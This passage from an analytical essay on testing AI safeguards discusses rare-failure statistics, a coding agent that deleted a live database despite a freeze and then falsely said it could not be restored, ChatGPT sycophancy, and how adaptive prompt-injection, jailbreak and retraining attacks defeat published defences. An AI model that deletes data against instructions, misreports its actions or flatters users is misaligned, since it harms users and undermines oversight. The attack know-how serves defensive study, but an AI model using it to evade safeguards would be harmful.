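The way people use a system can also change after testing. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Flattery does little damage in a reply about a birthday speech, but it could do a great deal in a reply to someone planning to give up treatment for an illness. Even with the same filter and equally honest staff, the hospital might have a similar problem if it tested the filter on adults' notes and then opened a children's ward, where an ordinary adult dose can be dangerous.

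Finally, many failures may have a single cause. The rule of three assumes that each test is a separate chance to find a failure, but a bad update affects everyone who uses it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the incident, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality. For faults that arrive with an update, each update counts as one trial, and OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if all five had been faultless, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of a bad one would have been 45 percent, despite billions of satisfactory conversations with earlier versions.

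### Models that guess

Some failures in a benign environment are so common that rare-event statistics are unnecessary. For example, language models often answer a factual question wrongly when they could admit that they don't know, and the user may be unable to tell the guess from a correct answer.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of this behaviour in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers and refusals to answer, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The latest results come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

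| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still mislead users more often. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 percent of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Users might prefer Opus if they can check the answers, and Carbon otherwise.

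Artificial Analysis attributes models' guessing partly to the way developers grade them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. The firm's own index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that it gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2 percent and, later the same day, as 2 percent. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were too easy for models, so results from before and after are not strictly comparable.

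A law firm that wants to know how often a model will invent an answer needs to measure the rate on its own questions rather than assume it is 51 percent or 2 percent. It could ask the model 300 of its past questions and have lawyers check the answers. If the failure rate is near 50 percent, this would estimate it to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether every answer needs checking.

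### Agents that delete data

An AI agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, because it carries out actions itself. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

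Nobody had tried to trick the agent. Lemkin's instruction was a weak safeguard because the agent could still delete the data if it didn't follow the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that did not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the one customers rely on and make it easier to restore earlier versions. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Replit now states in its documentation that changes during development do not directly modify a published app's live data.

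Similar losses have occurred elsewhere. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, describes how PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Its founder blamed, among others, the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks agents completed safely. The count does show that these accidents happen with more than one product.

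### Safeguards that suffice

In a benign environment, a developer can rely on safeguards that let some failures through, because users aren't looking for the gaps. The developer should first test the model on a random sample of real requests, have people who know what a failure looks like judge the answers, and repeat the tests when use changes. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying their forecasts to live traffic by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. This would show when a model was getting closer to a bad failure and would reduce the problem of outdated tests.

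Staged release limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion requests a day, and an update makes it fail on one request in 100,000. If the developer releases the update to everyone at once, it will cause 10,000 failures on the first day. If the developer first releases it to users who send 0.1 percent of the requests, it will cause about ten a day. If one affected user in 20 reports the fault, the developer has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report within six days, after about 60 failures.

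Testing with early users shows how a model will behave in wider use only if those users resemble the later ones. Artificial Analysis noted in October that Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users. Selected users may ask different things from the general public, as may the volunteers in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o incident.

User reports work well for faults that users can recognise. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Reports are much less useful when a model guesses, since a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. To catch these errors, the developer needs someone to check a random sample of answers, or the system needs to cite sources that users can check.

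Some mistakes are too harmful to discover only through complaints, so the system should ask a person to confirm before an agent deletes data, sends money or publishes a document. The software around the model has to enforce the pause, because the model may ignore an instruction to wait for approval, as Replit's agent did. Asking about every action would slow the work and encourage people to approve without reading, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo.

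Many of the failures that testing misses can be repaired afterward. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. Replit keeps seven days of history for a live database on its Core plan and 28 days on more expensive plans, according to its *Data recovery* page. A Core customer who notices a deletion after ten days can't recover the data from that history.

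These measures are much stronger together than alone. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks, the person who confirms commands overlooks one such command in ten, and one backup in 100 is unusable. The company will permanently lose data about once in ten million tasks. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the three failures have unrelated causes, which is a reasonable assumption when nobody is trying to cause them together, unless the agent can also delete the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of television, which then could not air.

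### Harms too large to learn from

Staged release, user reports and repair all require some failures to happen first. That is acceptable if the failures are flattering replies or deleted files that the owner can restore, but not if the first failure could kill many people. Jones and colleagues make the same point about high-stakes risks, for which "even a single failure can be catastrophic".

A model that controls the pressure in a chemical plant might make 1,000 decisions a year that could each cause an explosion if wrong. If it has passed 10,000 realistic simulations without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent by the rule of three. At that rate, the chance of an explosion within ten years is 95 percent. The true rate may well be lower, but even someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after those simulations, put the chance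 of at least one failure in the next 10,000 decisions at about one half. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence that an equally long deployment will be free of failures, and stopping the model after its first mistake doesn't help if that mistake destroys the plant.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its account of the GPT-4o update. It tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about, such as help with biological weapons, and accepts that it will discover subtler problems, such as changes in tone, through real use. For the severe risks, developers can search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for a random sample to include one. Jones and colleagues note that developers who do this may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Finding no failures would be even weaker evidence if the model behaves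 differently when it detects a test.

The plant's operator would do better to make the outcome independent of the model. A mechanical relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure prevents the explosion whatever the model outputs, and engineers can test the valve separately. Without such a barrier, the operator would need evidence that the model fails less than once in millions of decisions, and ordinary testing on that scale is usually too expensive.

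## Why the same tests fail against an attacker who adapts

Ordinary tests can predict how often honest users will encounter a failure, but not how quickly an attacker will find one. Even if a chatbot's filter fails on only one request in a million in such tests, the time an attacker needs to find a failure depends largely on how much each failed attempt reveals about the filter.

### Guessing and searching

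An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can only keep guessing. If each guess has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in k guesses is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at one in a million, that comes to 0.1 percent after 1,000 guesses and 63 percent after a million.

Suppose an attacker has a list of a million candidate requests, exactly one of which works, and each reply reveals which half of the remaining candidates contains it. The attacker can narrow the list to about 1,000 after ten replies and to one after twenty, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The filter still fails on only one random request in a million, so ordinary tests would give the same result whether or not replies reveal this information.

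No real filter gives away that much. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, study the cases in between. They measure in bits how much a reply reveals about whether an attack works. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An attacker who accepts a probability ε of failing needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most information that one reply can reveal. For a 1 percent chance of failing, that means at least 7 queries if each reply reveals one bit, 67 if it reveals a tenth of a bit, and 665 if it reveals a hundredth.

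Counting bits also explains the gap between the two searches above. Picking one candidate out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a reply that halves the list gives one bit. When a filter only blocks or allows each random guess, its reply gives about 0.00002 bits, because the answer is almost always "blocked", so collecting 20 bits takes nearly a million guesses.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the theory on seven language models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who did not adjust to the replies needed far more queries. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer ones.

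### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks that were written without the safeguard in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker tailors the attack to the safeguard. Researchers use "adaptive" in two slightly different ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses it for an attacker who builds the attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of its design. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attacker who watches how the deployed system behaves and revises the attack in response. A real attacker may know a safeguard's design but be unable to watch the deployed system, or the reverse.

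Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a system stops attacks that are already in circulation. They are a poor guide to how it will handle new attacks, partly because developers often build safeguards around the same known examples. According to He and colleagues, many defences against prompt injection check whether text resembles earlier injections. An attacker can keep the same request but reword it until the resemblance is gone.

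The defender usually has to move first and has the harder task because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that there is no way past a defence, while an attacker has to find only one. Carlini (2024) describes an image defence that a leading security conference had accepted. By changing one line of the code used to evaluate it, Carlini reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. The developers added a component to stop the attack, then started on a third version after Carlini broke the second with another one-line change.

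Athalye and colleagues had documented the same problem on a larger scale in 2018. They examined nine image defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, which their developers claimed would withstand white-box attacks. The usual attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, a calculation of how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defences relied on making this calculation useless, so the usual attack could no longer find the images that fooled the classifier, although those images still existed.

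Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks against these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set. The developers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to carry out that attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

The other two defences held up. Both trained the classifier on attack images, and the better one kept 47 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, compared with about 95 percent for an undefended classifier that nobody is attacking.

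After this, adaptive tests became standard, but developers did not always run them well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single method would have broken all thirteen, so a developer who runs only one adaptive attack may miss the one that works.

### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models went through the same cycle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some screen text with a classifier, and some rely on information hidden from the attacker.

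Most of the original papers had reported a near-zero attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeds. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to raise the rate above 90 percent for most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1 percent with static attacks, but adaptive attacks raised them to 95 percent or more on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 69 percent of the time against Prompt Sandwiching.

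The table compares two of the threat models on prompt injection. The static figures come from one standard attack template. The adaptive figures are the share of 80 scenarios in which an automated search found a working attack within 800 attempts. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

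| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini stopped every static attack even with no defence added, so the static test could not show whether any of the defences helped. Some appeared to help in the adaptive test, although results varied a lot between runs and small differences may be due to chance. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection of the defences in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

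Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 95 percent of the time with full information about how the defence worked and 76 percent of the time with none. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only a minority of the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent, so the participants' success in every scenario depended on many people trying.

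Most of the participants' attempts failed. In one scenario using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4 percent succeeded with it. A reduction that large would discourage many casual attackers. But 0.4 percent is one attempt in 250, so in a contest with hundreds of people, somebody is likely to succeed.

### Adaptation or just more attempts

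Attackers in these tests made many attempts, so repetition alone might explain their success, without any adaptation. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the two explanations in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They built 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, while another model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

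| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A developer who scored only the first round would have concluded that all three models were almost perfectly safe. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have produced more successful attacks.

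Jain and colleagues then took away the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios but still allowed 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 when they could not. If repetition explained the results, the two success rates should have been about equal. With so few trials, the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10 percent, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

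When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57 percent to 31 percent. This contrasts with the long conversations described earlier, in which a model's answers became less safe as the exchange went on. Memory may help a model recognise repeated attempts at the same thing, but it can also let an attacker build on earlier concessions. An attacker who can open a new session can choose whether the model sees the earlier exchanges.

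Once an attacker has found a working input, anyone can try to reuse it. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks, the inputs worked again on the same model 67 percent of the time and on the other two models 12 percent of the time. A jailbreak posted online is therefore a serious problem for the product it was written for and a smaller one for its competitors. Some models were much more exposed than others. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays.

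### A test is only as strong as its attacker

By late 2026, human-written attacks from a public contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers had therefore solved prompt injection. The Google DeepMind researchers had 16 AI agents share notes while looking for a working attack in each of 100 scenarios, with a combined limit of 320 attempts per scenario.

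Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most resistant defender. It broke its own defences in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 percent within 320. Three open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, failed in 99 percent of scenarios.

Attackers running on weaker models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. A developer who had tested only with those attackers would have judged the model nearly unbreakable, even though the test was adaptive. A good result can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model comes out, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

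The 34 percent figure may overstate the danger from harmful instructions. The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose these to test whether the model would follow a stranger's instructions at all. A model that follows such instructions might still refuse to send a stranger the user's passwords.

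A study by He and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive results than Nasr and colleagues did. They tested seven defences on a small Qwen model and recorded the most successful attack against each. The average success rate was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The choice of cases may explain part of both gaps, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used only 40, which the researchers had picked for being vulnerable.

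He and colleagues also trained a new defence, RETA, that has the model check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Most of the older defences did much worse, and RETA doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording. But He and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, as the developers of the thirteen broken defences in Tramèr's study had done. Tests by outside researchers trying to break RETA would provide stronger evidence.

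### One defence with several verdicts

Changing the threat model can reverse a study's conclusion about the same defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows this for distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies want to prevent rivals from copying their models this way. One defence, antidistillation sampling, slightly changes how the original model chooses its words so that its answers remain useful to customers but make poor training material.

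In the original evaluation, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40 percent but also lowered the original model's by about 20 percent. The evaluators assumed that the copier would ask each question once and train on the answer. Libon and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 5,231 school mathematics problems and varied what the copier could do.

First they deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which required no further access to the original model. This alone recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy. Next they allowed more queries on the same problems. Doubling the number restored almost all of the copy's accuracy at the three mildest settings of the defence. Finally, they assumed a service that lets customers write the opening of the model's answer, as some do. With enough queries, the copy then recovered almost fully at every setting that left the original model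 reasonably useful.

Limiting how many queries each customer can make may not stop copiers. Libon and colleagues argue that the defence makes honest customers ask more often, because the original model gets more answers wrong. If each answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts per question on average. A query limit has to allow for these extra attempts, and the company can't easily stop copiers from using them too. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier the same allowance, the copy recovered almost all of its accuracy at the stronger settings, where the defence was supposed to work best.

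The company therefore can't rely on the original 40 percent figure to decide whether to use the defence. It would have to know how many queries a copier could make and which features its service offers. If it later added a feature, it would need to test the defence again.

### Do the tests assume too much

Critics can reasonably object that these experiments give attackers more resources and information than most real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues assume plentiful computing power and say they aim to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that how much a vulnerability matters in practice depends on what realistic attackers can spend and stand to gain. It recommends reporting risk as a function of the computing power an attack uses.

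Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is convincing, but it wouldn't be if the first defence took ten years to break. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rest on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but they don't think a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is enough.

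Most of the attacks on language models took little effort. When the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. The contest participants typed their attacks into a web page. The effort of attacking would have protected these systems only if the developer had cut attackers off very early.

The objection about access is stronger. Contest participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions and immediately find out whether they had succeeded. Someone who sends the hospital a malicious referral letter sees neither the summary nor the reasoning behind it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that if the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, the search for a successful attack becomes essentially random. Hiding part of the feedback also helps. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted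 61 percent of attacks when the attacker could read its reasoning and 73 percent when the attacker could not.

But if the hospital uses a publicly available model, the letter writer can open an account, imitate the hospital's set-up and test attacks on the copy with full feedback. The replay results suggest that an attack found this way would often work on the real system, though less reliably if the hospital's instructions or filters differ from the imitation. The hospital is safer if attackers can't obtain the same model or don't know which one it uses.

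Testing each defence alone also misses the benefit of combining them. Suppose three filters each let through one request in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a random request has a one in a million chance of passing all three. But an attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request may be able to get past them one at a time. Similarly, a lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but a thief needs at most 300 tries to open it if each dial clicks at the right position. Combining filters therefore helps most when the attacker can't tell which one blocked the request.

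Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models for their main experiment. In a smaller test with those defences on, an attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios. The attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts than in the main experiment, so the result doesn't show how much the extra defences contributed.

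Some safeguards outside the model did hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which an attacker tried to extract secrets, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was a check in ordinary program code that examined each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. We can't use the rule of three to set an upper limit on future leaks, because the attacks were not a random sample of those to come. A better reason to trust the check is that an attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore its rules.

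Nasr and colleagues likewise left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of work. The twelve broken defences are therefore strong evidence about safeguards that depend on a model's judgement, but much weaker evidence about limits on what a system can do.

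Libon and colleagues suggest setting the attacker's budget by what the attack is worth compared with the attacker's next-best option, and reporting results for several budgets. With Gemini 4 Argon, for example, a developer who can reliably stop an attacker after 150 attempts could plan around the 13 percent success rate, if the attacker is no stronger than the one tested. If attackers can open new accounts and continue, even the 34 percent measured after 320 attempts may be too low.

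## Attackers with no limit on effort, and released model weights

A developer who plans around 150 or 320 attempts assumes that the attacker will eventually stop. Premise 4, that attackers have the resources to find inputs on which a learned safeguard fails, is easiest to justify if the attacker never has to stop. People use "unlimited" to describe attackers with unlimited computation, unlimited queries, or enough money and patience to outlast a particular defence.

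Encryption illustrates the difference. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who tests a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. An attacker with unlimited computation could break the encryption, but no budget could buy close to enough. Cryptographers usually settle for this kind of security. They can easily strengthen it, because each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work.

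Learned safeguards have a far smaller margin. The adaptive attacks on language models by Nasr and colleagues usually needed at most a few hundred attempts. A retraining attack described below took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor per hour.

A safeguard can stop most real attackers if breaking it costs more than they can spend. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the least to break. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound set by how far they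 searched, so the true cost could be slightly or vastly higher. A cost of $14,000 would deter most hobbyists, but a government could spend a thousand times as much.

### Unlimited computation with limited queries

An attacker with unlimited computation can still lack information. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who can compute anything and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples. The attacker can learn about the trained classifier only by sending it inputs and seeing which of two labels it assigns. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that gives some attacker a 99 percent chance of causing at least half the errors that full knowledge would allow.

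Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale. With no queries, many classifiers are consistent with what the attacker knows, and an attack that works on one may fail on another. Each query lets the attacker rule some of them out. As the number of queries approaches infinity, the attacker learns the classifier's output for every input and can plan as if it had full knowledge.

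They also prove a minimum. Suppose that any one fixed attack would work on at most a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced. The attacker then needs at least

log₂(0.99/s)

queries. If s is one in a million, that is 20 queries, and if s is one in a billion, it is 30. The minimum grows slowly, so a defender who wants to force attackers to make thousands of queries needs a training process whose results are extremely hard to predict.

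A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, so learning how it behaves in one region reveals little about the others. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, on an artificial two-dimensional task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They suspect that neural networks are much less secure in this respect, and they prove nothing about language models. Their work shows that a limit on queries can protect a system that fails on some inputs, provided the attacker can't get the same answers elsewhere.

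### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several theorems seem to show that no amount of training or filtering can make a language model safe. Each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular product.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where α is the bad part's initial share. A sentence typical of the bad part makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. If β measures how strongly an average sentence does this, a prompt of

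(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad part, where ε is the gap that remains.

Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, then by the formula the attacker needs about five sentences. If the developer made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would need only about three more. In encryption, by contrast, a small effort by the defender multiplies the attacker's work.

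The theorem applies only if the bad part exists and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes, so it doesn't apply to behaviour that a model cannot produce. It also doesn't cover separate filters, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. Their experiments tested attitudes such as disagreeableness, which a model can express without knowing anything dangerous.

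*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that filters judging the meaning of a model's output are limited. The first is that a model can write computer programs, and no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it will do something forbidden. This rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter could still block every program it can't verify, which would also block many harmless ones. The second is that an attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces and assemble them afterwards. This is more troubling in practice, though it works only for an attacker who knows how to divide the task and put the answers together.

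*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which a sender can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to solve it. If the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

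The attacker in this proof needs very little computation, so the result doesn't depend on an unlimited adversary. However, Ball and colleagues prove only that some model exists for which every fast filter fails. They acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived, because it looks for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions it finds in them. The proof also assumes that many different innocent prompts exist. If the hospital's system accepted only a patient number and a date, an attacker would have almost nowhere to hide a request.

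They prove a related result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this proof, they construct both the model and the rule for which outputs are harmful. Neither result covers a safeguard that can inspect the model's internal workings.

Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that control digital money. People had considered the flaw a theoretical curiosity until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This precedent is a good reason not to call a filter provably safe, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone will exploit a real model in this way.

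An input that makes a model fail may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence. In image research, testers use this to check their own methods, because an attacker allowed to replace the whole picture should always succeed. The check didn't work for language models at the time because automated attacks often failed even without constraints, although people succeeded by hand.

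### When the attacker has the model

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model comes closest to having no limit on effort. The attacker can send it any number of queries in private, and nobody can close an account or withdraw access. Code that checks the model's replies held up well in the tests described earlier, but it gives no protection here because the attacker chooses what software to run around the model. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so attackers can take years and use methods that nobody knew at release.

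Attackers may not need any of these advantages. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But three kinds of jailbreak, which took an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, each succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area. The quickest was an unchanged copy of a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

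Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service and did not retrain the model. DeepSeek could block these jailbreaks on its service, but they would still work on every downloaded copy.

Retraining is a more thorough way to remove refusals. FAR.AI's earlier *Illusory Safety* (2025) tested an open-weight DeepSeek model and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose developers kept the weights private but sold retraining as a service. Retraining could make all four comply with harmful requests. A company that sells retraining can inspect the customer's data or stop offering the service, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it without anyone's permission.

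### Testing a model after removing its refusals

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, testing how often it refuses shows little about the risk of releasing it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible and then measured what it could do (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

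Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Additional training brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

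OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. The version retrained for hacking scored below o3 throughout and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area.

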